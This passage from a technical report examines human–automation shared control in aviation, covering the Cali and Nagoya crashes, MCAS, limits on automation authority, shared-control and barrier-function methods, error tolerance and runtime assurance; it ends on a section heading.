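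Pump errors are rare but not negligible. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a study of 82,698 young surgical patients that found pump errors in 0.19% of cases. About 63% of those patients had some adverse outcome, such as nausea or poor pain relief.

### The Cali accident

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending toward Cali, Colombia, in a valley between high mountains. According to Aeronautica Civil's official *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the controller offered the crew a straight-in approach to a different runway from the one they had planned. The two pilots accepted after a four-second exchange. They now had to descend faster, find and read a new chart, and reprogram the flight management computer, all at once.

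The chart marked Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, with the letter R, so one of the pilots entered R. But in the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles away. Colombia had assigned the same letter to both. The database could not hold duplicates, and the company that compiled it had given R to the beacon in the larger city. Entering R brought up a list of beacons sorted by distance, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing. To find Rozo, a pilot had to type its full name.

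Investigators repeated the entry in a simulator. A white dashed line appeared, pointing off the map to the east-northeast. When they executed the command, the simulated aircraft turned that way and the line became solid magenta.

The preview therefore contained a clue to the error. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) notes that pilots could identify a beacon by its coordinates, which took time, or more easily by the projected path on the map. But the coordinates didn't include the name "Bogotá", and the map showed no mountains. Because the error was a mistake, not a slip, seeing R on the screen matched the pilot's plan. A message that the beacon was 130 miles away, when the airport was less than 40, would have tested his assumption better.

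The airline required pilots to get the other pilot's spoken approval before executing a course change. According to findings reproduced by the FAA, the pilot neither got that approval nor verified the selection.

An earlier command had removed useful feedback. When the captain programmed a direct route to Cali, the computer deleted every waypoint in between, including Tulua, the beacon where the approach began. The crew kept looking for Tulua after they had passed it.

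The wrong turn lasted 98 seconds, and at about 280 knots the aircraft flew more than seven nautical miles in that time. Like the pump's dose, this distance depends on the speed and the time taken to detect the error. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots often learn of such an error only when air traffic control points it out, but Cali had no radar. The controller later told investigators that one of the captain's requests had made no sense to him, but his English was too limited to ask about it.

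The crew then turned back to the right. This did not undo the effects of the earlier turn, because a mountain ridge now lay between the aircraft and the runway. They needed to climb first, but they were still descending. Nearly two minutes into the right turn, the ground proximity warning sounded. The crew added full power and raised the nose, but 12 seconds later the aircraft hit trees near the top of the ridge. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

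Aeronautica Civil concluded that the crew's actions had caused the accident. The contributing factors quoted by the Aviation Safety Network include the deleted waypoints and the differences between names on the charts and in the computer. The crew had good reason to abandon the approach once they were unsure where they were. But nobody had told them that R could mean two beacons, and the design relied on them to discover this while they were busy.

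Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Recommendations* (2022) recommends that the FAA have manufacturers keep the intermediate waypoints and make displays match the charts as closely as possible. It also recommends training pilots to recognize when the computer has become an obstacle. Boeing had already developed software that kept the waypoints, but the aircraft in the Cali accident didn't have it.

### What the steps cost

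Splitting an action into steps takes time that some emergencies don't allow. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators among the devices that have to act without waiting for a person. Their designers have to do the checking beforehand, through careful design and extensive testing. Where a person does act, they should ideally be able to get the system out of a hazardous state in a single step.

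At Cali, the crew had to take several actions to avoid the mountain, and they missed one. They had extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, and did not retract them when the warning sounded. The NTSB calculated that if they had retracted them within a second of starting to climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher and might have cleared the mountain. At least eight types of jet retracted these panels automatically at full thrust, while 37 did not. Boeing's engineers warned that automatic retraction on the 757 could push the nose down, and that the nose might then rise too far as the pilot pulled back and the thrust increased. Combining steps saves time, but the pilot has to handle their effects all at once.

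People can also confirm a step without reading it. Relias Media's *Warning issued for infusion pump* reports that some nurses pressed "enter" out of habit and accepted the pump's default concentration. If the default is right 99 times in 100, the habit is usually harmless, and the nurse gets no cue when the default is wrong. Nurses would probably confirm an extra screen out of habit too, and approval prompts in AI agents have the same problem. Leaving the field blank makes the check part of the task, because the nurse has to read the label and enter the concentration.

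Some actions, such as landing a plane, can be broken off only up to a certain point. In 2011 the NTSB recommended that manuals for turbine-powered aircraft specify a point in the landing after which pilots should not try to take off again. On the Hawker Beechcraft 125-800A, a business jet, that point comes when the pilot deploys "lift dump", which sharply reduces the wings' lift so that the wheels can brake. Before deploying it, a pilot who doubts that the runway is long enough has to decide whether to climb away.

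## Limits on how much the automation may command

Splitting an action into steps gives people time to notice an error. They also need enough control to correct it, so designers limit how much the automation may command. A well-chosen limit works even before anyone notices that the automation is wrong.

### How far, how fast and how much in total

A position limit caps how far the automation may move a control. Raising the limit makes the automation more useful when it is right, but also makes its errors harder to counteract. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) gives Boeing's original limit for MCAS as 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement per command, about a quarter of the later limit of 2.5 degrees.

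A rate limit caps how fast the control may move, which gives the person time to respond. If the automation moves a surface at r degrees per second up to a limit of L degrees, and the pilot responds after t seconds, the pilot has to deal with

movement = the smaller of r × t and L

If the automation can move a control surface by at most 4 degrees, at 0.5 degrees per second, a pilot who responds three seconds after the surface starts moving faces a deflection of 1.5 degrees. At 2 degrees per second, the surface reaches its limit in two seconds, so the same pilot faces the full 4 degrees.

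A cumulative limit caps the total movement from several commands. Without one, a position limit that resets with each command may fail to protect anyone, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### Overriding and disconnecting

Designers can also let the person override the automation by pushing hard on the controls. In some designs, the override lasts only while the person keeps pushing, and the automation resumes when they let go. In others, the push disconnects the automation until someone switches it back on. Disconnecting stops the automation from opposing the person, but it also stops any useful work the automation was doing, and the person has to notice that it is off.

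The force needed to disconnect the autopilot should be high enough that a pilot who brushes against the control column doesn't disconnect it by accident, but low enough that a pilot doesn't struggle against the autopilot without disconnecting it. The override also has to cover every surface that the automation can move. On the Airbus A300, a push of about 33 pounds on the column normally disconnected the autopilot, but not in the modes for landing and for breaking off a landing.

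### China Airlines 140

On the evening of April 26, 1994, a China Airlines A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. Japan's final report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), lists this first in its account of the causes.

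The engines gained power, and the aircraft leveled off at a little over 1,000 feet, above its path to the runway. The captain noticed the error and told the first officer to disengage the go-around mode. According to the FAA's case study, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the first officer then switched on the autopilot while trying to get back down to the path. Because the go-around mode was still active, the autopilot began to fly a climb.

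The first officer pushed the column forward to lower the nose. In this mode he could overpower the autopilot's elevator commands, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer and moved it to raise the nose. The stabilizer had about three times the elevator's area. According to the NTSB (1994), the stabilizer moved for 18 seconds, from 5.3 degrees to its limit, and the autopilot stayed on for another 12 seconds.

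The first officer also tried the trim switches on his control wheel, but they had no effect in go-around mode. Pilots heard a sound when the stabilizer moved if they were trimming by hand, but not if the autopilot was trimming. The position indicators were on the center pedestal, outside the view of a pilot looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark.

The autopilot was off by the time the aircraft reached about 700 feet, but the stabilizer remained where the autopilot had left it. The aircraft had slowed, so another automatic system added thrust to prevent a stall. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up, and the elevator could no longer hold the nose down. The captain took over without knowing the stabilizer's position, met strong resistance and decided to go around, which added still more thrust. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots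 and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

By the time the autopilot was disconnected, the crew therefore also had to undo what it had done, but they didn't know they needed to.

Airbus's manual warned of this danger, which had arisen in earlier incidents. In March 1985 an A300 crew pushed against the autopilot during a descent until the stabilizer reached its nose-up limit, and the nose later rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. In 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers, as the first officer did at Nagoya. In 1991 an Airbus A310 near Moscow pitched up violently three times before its crew regained control.

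In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that let a 33-pound push by the pilot disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines put it off until the aircraft needed other maintenance. The NTSB thought that a disconnection when the pilot pushed, or a warning that the stabilizer was moving, would probably have prevented the accident. It also objected to the 400-foot cutoff, because below that height the stabilizer could still reach its limit before landing.

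Boeing and Douglas aircraft had several ways to end a conflict between the pilot and the stabilizer trim. On some, pushing the column against the stabilizer's movement cut power to the trim. MCAS could not work with such a cutout, because it was meant to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling back.

The FAA describes the Japanese investigation as focused mainly on the crew, while FlightGlobal reported that investigators blamed both Airbus's design and the airline's pilots and training. The commission's recommendations support FlightGlobal's account, because they include changes to the autopilot's override, protection against an out-of-trim stabilizer and a clearer warning when the stabilizer moves, as well as better training.

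In "Wrong, Strong, and Silent" (2024), Sidney Dekker and David Woods call automation strong when it has a lot of authority, silent when people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next, and difficult to direct when people can't easily change its behavior. The A300's autopilot fits this description well. Their main example is MCAS, which moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could move it back with their trim switches.

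They argue that such automation will sometimes act on a false model of the world, and that developers should treat this as a major failure and analyze and test every design for it. Otherwise, each accident leads only to a fix for its immediate cause. The history of the A300 supports them, since several crews had run into the same problem before the Nagoya crash. But their evidence consists of accidents and leaves out the flights that strong automation saved, so designers can't use it to determine how much authority is too much.

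### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's yielding ones

Software can also limit the pilot. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, from the A320 onward, the computers normally refuse commands that would stall the aircraft, bank it past about 67 degrees or load it beyond 2.5 g, which is two and a half times its weight. The last two limits roughly match, because in a level turn

load = 1 / cos(bank angle)

and at 67 degrees this comes to about 2.6. The A300 at Nagoya was an older design without these limits.

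Boeing's 777 is also fly-by-wire, but pilots can override its limits. If a pilot banks past 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel resists, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

A hard limit lets a pilot act quickly without having to find the stall point by feel. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the software will hold about the steepest climb the aircraft can manage without stalling. On a Boeing, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull while watching for the stall warning.

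Limits that the pilot can override suit emergencies that the designers did not foresee. In the 1985 China Airlines dive, the captain pulled the 747 out with loads well beyond its design limit. The aircraft was damaged, but it landed. A hard 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery, but limits on bank and angle of attack might have kept the aircraft from entering the dive.

Hard limits also depend more on good data than yielding limits, which a pilot can override. On Qantas 72, false readings caused the hard limits to force the aircraft into a dive. On Air France 447, the limits switched off after false readings, and the copilot then pulled the aircraft into a stall. A pilot can override a yielding limit when it intervenes wrongly, but also when it intervenes correctly.

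Neither philosophy is clearly safer, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways. The contrast also has exceptions. With Boeing's MCAS, for example, pulling back on the column did not stop it.

### Adding the commands

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, start from the simplest model of two parties acting at once, in which the control surface receives the sum of their commands:

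u = y_h + y_a

Here y_h is the human's command and y_a is the automation's. If the pilot commands 6 degrees nose-up and the automation 4 degrees nose-down, the surface moves 2 degrees nose-up. The pilot can always outweigh the automation if the automation's command limit is smaller than the pilot's.

When the two act through different surfaces, as at Nagoya, the model has to include how powerful each surface is. In Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, the equation has this form:

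rate of change = f(x) + g_h(x) u_h + g_r(x) u_r

The first term is what the system would do by itself in state x. The factors g_h and g_r turn the human's and the robot's commands into their effects. The human can counteract the robot only if the human's largest command times g_h exceeds the robot's largest command times g_r.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the elevator can move 15 degrees and each degree of stabilizer has the same effect as two degrees of elevator. The pilot can then counteract at most 7.5 degrees of unwanted stabilizer. If the automation may move the stabilizer by 5 degrees, the pilot needs 10 degrees of elevator to counteract it and has 5 left for flying the aircraft. A designer who compared only the angles would wrongly conclude that the pilot had 10 degrees left.

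Both factors depend on the state of the aircraft, including its speed, so a limit that leaves the pilot a comfortable margin in one part of a flight may leave too little in another.

### Giving each party a share

Instead of adding the commands, software can take a weighted average:

q = α q_m + (1 − α) q_h

The machine's command is q_m, the human's is q_h, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full machine control). If the machine aims for 20 millimeters, the human aims for 50 and α is 0.8, the combined command is 26 millimeters.

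The automation's share of control can change from moment to moment. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015), Owan, Garbini and Devasia set this share to one minus the probability that the machine would fail. They tested this with a robot arm that had to put a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft manufacturing. The robot followed a fixed path to the hole's expected position, while the operator could see through a camera where the hole actually was.

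The machine's share depended on the distance d to the expected position of the surface and on the typical error σ in that position, which was 10 millimeters:

α = ½ [1 + erf(d / (σ√2))]

The machine's share of control followed erf, a function derived from the bell curve. The machine had 98% of the control 20 millimeters from the expected surface, 84% at 10 millimeters and 50% on reaching it. It therefore had most of the control during the approach, and the operator gained influence near the surface, where precision mattered.

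Without the operator, the robot failed on most attempts when the hole was more than 6 millimeters off. With shared control, all 70 attempts succeeded, with the hole up to 30 millimeters off. The average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one operator who already knew the system.

The automation's share of control sometimes switched rapidly back and forth near the goal when the human's command and the automation's were far apart. Owan and colleagues stopped this by smoothing the changes over about 0.08 seconds, slightly faster than a human reflex.

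Their extension to several possible failures wrongly gives the machine more control when there are more reasons to doubt it. It sets the machine's share of control at one minus the product of the failure probabilities. With one possible failure of probability 0.5, the machine gets 50% of the control. With two independent failures, each of probability 0.5, it gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. A more sensible share would be the probability that neither failure occurs, which is 25%.

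Averaging the two commands can also be worse than following either one. If the driver steers left around a tree and the automation steers right, weighting them equally sends the car into the tree. Basing the automation's share of control on its estimate of its own reliability protects people only from the failures that the estimate covers. On the Lion Air flight, nothing in MCAS marked the false sensor reading as doubtful, so such a rule could have given MCAS most of the control.

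### Feeling the other party's command

A force-feedback stick or wheel lets the person feel a disagreement as it begins. Owan and colleagues used a force that worked like a spring with some damping:

F = −k(q_h − q_m) − b × (speed of the operator's hand)

The farther the operator moved from the machine's path, the harder the device pulled back. Its stiffness rose with the machine's share of control, from 10 to 75 newtons per meter. At 30 millimeters from the path, the pull was between 0.3 and 2.25 newtons, light enough for the operator to overcome. The operator could feel how reliable the machine's path was likely to be. Eraslan and colleagues mention another design that adjusts the guidance according to how tightly the operator grips the control.

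*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of sharing with traded control in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. At some point in every automated trial, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash.

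In the shared mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the traded mode, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton meters of torque, which is a light touch. It gradually resumed steering after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. Each driver did four trials in each mode.

Drivers reacted much faster in the shared mode, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also applied less peak torque to the wheel (a difference of 0.57 standard deviations) and had more time left before a collision (0.35). The researchers found no difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation opposed each other's steering.

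Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. In the shared mode, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's, and in the traded mode when the driver took over authority. The longer time to collision doesn't have this problem. The traded mode had no warnings or takeover requests, which a real car might have. The drivers were aged 23 to 36, came from one university and knew that the automation could fail. The researchers present their results as a trial of their method, not as general findings about drivers.

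Drivers who reacted later tended to report having more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A driver's feeling of control is therefore a poor measure of whether they can prevent a crash.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter can sit between the automation and the controls, let safe commands through and reduce the others. One way to build it uses a barrier function, a number b that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires

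rate of change of b ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer.

In the bath example, b could be the room left below the rim, in liters. With γ at 0.5 per minute, the water may rise by at most half the remaining room per minute. A tap that delivers 10 liters a minute can run freely until 20 liters of room remain. The filter then reduces the flow as the bath fills, to 5 liters a minute when 10 liters of room remain and to 1 liter a minute when 2 remain, so the bath never overflows.

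For a shared control system, the filter solves a small optimization problem many times a second. Among the commands that satisfy every barrier condition, it chooses the one closest to the automation's original command. In symbols, it minimizes

(y_a − y_wanted)²

subject to those conditions. Adding another limit means adding another barrier, without redesigning the rest.

### Limits that drift with the fault

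A filter on the automation's commands needs limits that a fault in the automation can't shift. Uzun and Yildiz found that a method they had published a year earlier lacked such limits. It kept the pilot's workload within limits that adapted to the flight, and calculated those limits from the aircraft's actual movements. Faulty automation also changes those movements, so the limits shifted with the fault and the filter kept admitting the bad command. Similarly, a device that lets a car go 5 km/h faster than its current speed will never stop it from accelerating.

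Their new method calculates the limits from what would have happened without the automation. It works like this:

1. The software measures workload as w = y_h² + (rate of change of y_h)². A pilot who makes larger or faster inputs has a higher workload.
2. When the assistance switches on, the software starts a simulation of the same aircraft with a model pilot and no assistance. The simulation begins in the aircraft's actual state and follows the same target.
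3. The software compares the real state x with the simulated state x̄. The difference is e = x − x̄.
4. One barrier keeps this difference inside a narrow tube around the simulated flight. The condition is eᵀWe ≤ η², where the matrix W sets how much each kind of deviation counts and η sets the width of the tube.
5. Two more barriers keep the workload between a lower and an upper limit. Both follow the simulated workload, with a margin for the most that the real one can differ inside the tube. The lower limit is there because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.
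6. The filter passes on the command closest to the original one that satisfies all three barriers.

In their model, Uzun and Yildiz assume a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft alone, so turning the assistance off always satisfies the conditions and the filter always has a solution. They prove that a system that starts within the limits stays within them, as long as the model is correct.

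They tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 fighter, in which the pilot had to follow a changing target for the angle of the nose. The assistance was a copy of the pilot model and switched on after ten seconds. They then introduced four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone, whose typical error was 0.0613 radians, or about 3.5 degrees:

| Assistance | Without filter | With filter | Time the filter was active |
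|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Growing steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The filter greatly reduced the harm from every fault. With the overly strong assistance, the largest deviation in workload fell from 2.43 to 0.02. But the filter also removed more than half of the benefit of assistance that worked normally. Both results occurred because the tube lets the automation move the aircraft only a little from where the pilot alone would have taken it, whether that helps or harms. A wider tube would let the automation help more, but would also let it do more harm.

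### The dependence on a model of the pilot

These simulations used the same equation for the "real" pilot and for the model pilot in the baseline. It calculated the pilot's response from the tracking error, with a fixed gain of 3, a fixed lead time of 0.2 seconds for anticipation and a fixed lag of 0.6 seconds. The model therefore matched the pilot perfectly, and the test could not show what happens when a pilot is tired, startled or just different from the model.

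If a startled pilot flies worse than the pilot model, the real aircraft leaves the simulated path even though the assistance is working properly. The filter can't identify the cause, so it might withdraw useful help just when the pilot needs it. A gust of wind could have a similar effect, because it moves the real aircraft and not the simulated one. The software also needs data on the pilot's goal. In a tracking task the target is given, but in an emergency the goal may change without the pilot entering anything.

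Ascencio Trejo and colleagues estimate how the human is behaving during the task. They note that assistance based on a wrong model of the person may be mistimed or too strong, so their software prepares several models of the person in advance. In the simplest, the person ignores the robot, while in others the person responds to what they expect the robot to do. During the task, the software compares each model's predicted movements with the actual ones, giving recent evidence more weight, and assigns each model a probability.

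The robot then chooses its action based on all of these probabilities rather than on the most likely model alone. In simulations, this led to a lower combined measure of error and effort than two simpler rules did. But the software can only recognize behavior that resembles one of its prepared models, and the tests involved no real people. If faulty assistance has already changed the person's behavior, an estimate that follows that behavior might also drift, as Uzun and Yildiz's earlier limits did.

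### A simulated alternative to MCAS

Curran and colleagues reject any fixed rule about whether the pilot or the software prevails. In their account, the original MCAS gave priority to the software and the redesigned one gives it to the pilot, so each version is vulnerable when the side it favors is wrong. They exaggerate the software's priority in the original when they write that it had absolute authority and no cutoff switch, because the stabilizer's cutout switches did stop it.

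The proposed Semi-Autonomous MCAS (SA-MCAS) uses evidence about the angle of attack to determine whether MCAS should lower the nose. It makes two estimates of the angle without reading it directly from the angle-of-attack sensors, one from the aircraft's motion through the air and one from a model of its lift. If the estimates agree, it compares them with the left and right sensor readings and rejects any reading that is too far off. If no reading remains, MCAS does nothing and the pilot keeps control. If a remaining reading indicates a stall, MCAS lowers the nose as often as necessary.

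SA-MCAS therefore doesn't judge the pilot's commands. It judges the data, and who prevails follows from that.

The researchers built a flight simulator model of all three versions from public information and checked it against the path of the Lion Air flight. They then introduced sensor errors and, in separate tests, had a simulated pilot pull the nose up until the aircraft stalled. These are the points at which the aircraft became unrecoverable:

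| Test | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's response time after a sudden sensor error | 2.80 s | No failure | No failure |
| Constant error added to the reading | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| Nose angle in a stall caused by the pilot | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Pilot's response time in such a stall | 5.63 s | 3.91 s | 5.63 s |

With the original MCAS, even a pilot who reacted within the three seconds Boeing assumed would have been slightly too late in the first test. The redesign solved the sensor problem but gave the pilot about 1.7 seconds less than the original did to recover from a real stall. In every test, SA-MCAS matched whichever of the two versions did better.

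The comparison between the versions is more useful than the exact times, which probably don't apply to real crews. The simulated pilot moved the stabilizer by turning the trim wheel by hand at 3.5 turns per second. Each degree took 18 turns, so reversing a full MCAS command would have taken about 13 seconds. Real pilots would normally use the electric switches first.

Curran and colleagues also argue that SA-MCAS can handle two sensors that are wrong in the same way, which the redesigned MCAS can't detect. This is plausible, but the errors in their main tests affected only one sensor. SA-MCAS's estimates also rely on other flight data, and on the real flights a bad angle-of-attack sensor corrupted the airspeed too. If a false reading got through, SA-MCAS could again issue repeated commands. The researchers would let pilots switch it off, so it would still need a human override.

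### When the protection is too weak

The main argument against tight limits is that they may prevent the automation from helping as well as from doing harm. In the stall simulations, the redesigned MCAS could make only one correction, which was not enough in a severe stall. Uzun and Yildiz's filter has a similar drawback. It keeps the aircraft close to the path the pilot alone would fly, so it offers little protection if that path ends in a crash.

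The argument is weaker for the MAX itself. MCAS was meant to give the control column the required feel near a stall, not to rescue an aircraft after a pilot had pulled its nose up to 50 degrees. It was reasonable to give up some help in that unlikely situation to prevent the failure that had caused two crashes. The same choice would be a bad one for a system whose main job is to prevent a stall or a collision.

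More authority would help in some cases where even SA-MCAS failed, mostly those in which the pilot took longer than six seconds to respond. Curran and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the FAA would have to approve the increase. The authority can be temporary. Automatic recovery systems, for example, can take full control for a few seconds when a crash is otherwise almost certain. The designer then has to make sure the system detects the danger correctly, since a false alarm would also give it full control.

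## Error tolerance: noticing and reversing errors in time

Limits on authority can slow an error or cap its effect, but someone or something still has to correct it. Designers can estimate whether there will be enough time to do so.

### The time test

Correcting an error takes several steps, and each one uses up time:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond < time until harm

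After someone reverses an error, the system still needs time to respond, which is easy to forget. When a pilot reopens a fuel valve, for example, the engine still has to restart.

Suppose a fighter is 2,000 feet above the ground and diving at an angle of 30 degrees, at 500 feet per second (about 300 knots). It loses 250 feet of height each second, so it will hit the ground in eight seconds. Pulling out of the dive also takes height, roughly

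h = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration of gravity (32 feet per second squared) and n the strength of the pull in multiples of g. At 5 g the aircraft needs about 260 feet, as much height as it loses in one more second of diving.

US guidance for testing autopilots allows the pilot one second to recognize a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. With the longer reaction time, the total is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 seconds, and the pilot recovers with three seconds left. If the pilot looks away and takes five seconds to notice the dive, the total rises to nine seconds and the plane crashes.

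The response times in the guidance poorly predict how long ordinary pilots take. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, explains that they are how long test pilots should wait before responding to a fault they know is coming. Manufacturers seem to have designed aircraft on the assumption that airline pilots, who don't know a fault is coming, would respond within the same times. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. Both captains in the MAX accidents took longer to respond than Boeing had assumed.

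GAMA recommends measuring how quickly representative pilots respond in realistic conditions, including when they are surprised. A 2020 US law bars the FAA, once it has issued the necessary regulations, from certifying a new airliner type unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about response times.

Average response time can't show whether a design gives all pilots enough time to notice and reverse an error. If most pilots need four seconds but one in ten needs twelve, an eight-second allowance is long enough for the average pilot but too short for one in ten.

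### Preventing errors and tolerating them

Designers can also try to prevent errors. Billings (1991) calls this error resistance in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of NASA guidelines. Clear displays, simple procedures and software that refuses certain actions under certain conditions all make an aircraft more resistant to error. Error tolerance covers the errors that happen anyway. Billings considers both necessary because people make some errors that no designer could predict.

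His guidelines include a version of the time test. Pilots need a warning early enough to find the error, and a way to correct it. If an action can't be corrected afterward, the system should question it before carrying it out.

It is often better for a system to question an action than to refuse it, because even an action that is nearly always wrong is occasionally right. A pilot who manually releases the cabin pressure has probably made an error but may be clearing smoke, so Billings would have the system ask for confirmation. Closing the fuel valves of both engines on a twin-engine airliner in flight is almost certainly an error, and he reports that pilots had done it at least twice.

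Other errors are harder to notice. A pilot who enters a wrong position into the flight management computer may see no effect for hours. Software can catch some of these errors by checking whether an entry is reasonable. For example, if an aircraft is in the eastern hemisphere, a waypoint with a west longitude between two with east longitudes is probably a typing error.

Billings recommends that designers decide which errors to guard against by using incident reports to find the most common ones and a hazard analysis to find the most dangerous. Designers should guard against the dangerous errors however rarely they appear in incident reports, since past reports may not include an error that would destroy the aircraft.

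### The US rule on crew errors

In 2013 the FAA made error management a design requirement for airliners. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives the purpose as reducing errors that the design itself encourages and helping crews to detect and manage the rest. The rule is section 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations, and eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* has the current text. The equipment must

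- give the crew the controls and information they need, in a clear form and in a way that suits the urgency of the task;
- make the crew aware of the effects of their actions, if safety depends on it;
- behave predictably and let the crew intervene;
- include, "to the extent practicable", means of managing the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

The last requirement does not cover lapses of skill in flying by hand, malicious acts, recklessness, or errors made under violence or threats. It covers a pilot who selects the wrong beacon, but not one who misjudges the flare and lands hard. Europe's version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also excludes manual flying skill and assumes the crew acts in good faith.

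The rule sets no time limit or acceptable error rate. A manufacturer could provide a way to correct an error but leave too little time to use it. The rule's wording about urgency gives the FAA grounds to object to this, and the time test would make that objection more precise.

### Feedback and undo

The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), the guidance that accompanies the rule, breaks feedback into stages. Where safety depends on it, the crew should be able to see that a control has been activated, that a slow function is still in progress, and what the system has done if this differs from the command. When a control moves something, such as the trim, through a range, they should also see its position within that range. If the system rejects an input, it must show this clearly.

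A switch's position shows only what the pilot asked for, which the FAA considers insufficient when the crew needs to know how the system responded. At Nagoya, the first officer needed to know how far the stabilizer had moved, but the indicator was outside his normal view.

Once the crew notices an error, an undo command is usually the quickest way to correct it, but it works only for things like a draft route or a display setting. If the aircraft has descended too far, the crew has to climb again, which takes time and may use up engine power or airspeed that they need for something else.

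The time needed to undo an action also includes the time needed to correct its side effects. If a pilot shuts down the wrong engine and restarts it, the aircraft has lost height in the meantime and may be off course. Designers who count only the time needed to press the button will overestimate how reversible the action is.

### Safe defaults and gradual loss of function

When nobody can correct an error in time, the equipment can automatically go to a safe default state, as a railway signal does when it turns red. In an aircraft, however, the safe state of one part may be dangerous for the whole. Billings describes engine controllers that cut an engine to idle if it turned too fast, without checking whether the other engines were running. Idling protects the engine from damage, but keeping its thrust is more important if it is the only one still working.

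People can also fail to notice that automation has switched off. If an autopilot stops working in steady flight, the aircraft may continue almost unchanged for a while with nobody flying it. Billings therefore insists that automation must never fail silently, which is why autopilots normally signal a disconnection with both a light and a sound.

Systems can also be designed to lose function gradually. Neogi and colleagues recommend several layers of fallback, each possibly doing less than the one before, and protection against failures spreading from one layer to the next. An aircraft might lose its automatic navigation, then its autopilot, then some of its flight protections, and the pilot could still land it.

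Each step down changes what the pilot has to do, so the crew needs to know which functions remain. Highly redundant systems make this difficult, because the aircraft may behave normally after losing two of its three computers. Billings leaves open whether to announce such partial failures, and suggests the answer may depend on how much redundancy is left. After the handover on Air France 447, the crew still had working flight controls but not the stall protection they were used to.

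### A simple controller that can take over

Some software is too complex for engineers to verify fully. In a 2018 report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues point to machine learning, where developers often can't fully specify the intended behavior. They also note that when automation has a problem in aviation, the usual remedy is to hand control to a person, which won't work if the person is absent or too slow.

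Runtime assurance lets simpler software take over from a complex controller. While the complex controller operates, a monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still recover the aircraft. A switch gives the backup control shortly before it would no longer be able to do so. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly, but they can accept that the complex controller will sometimes be wrong.

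The takeover height has to allow for the monitor's own delay. In the dive example, suppose the monitor needs 0.3 seconds to detect the danger and switch to the backup. The aircraft loses 75 feet in that time and another 260 feet in the pull-up, so this process has to begin at least 335 feet above the ground. The designer would add a margin for errors in the terrain map and for the time needed to reach 5 g.

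The filter in the previous section makes small changes to a command and leaves the original controller running. Runtime assurance replaces the controller, which is more disruptive but doesn't require every command to be corrected in advance. As with other redundant designs, a faulty sensor that feeds both the monitor and the complex controller can make the method fail.

In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog present an industry standard for this approach and research that began with collision avoidance for fighter aircraft. NASA has since extended the idea to several backups. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* describes software with functions for avoiding terrain and obstacles and for finding a safe place to land. A component called the Moral Compass gives control to whichever function has the highest priority for safety.

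### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

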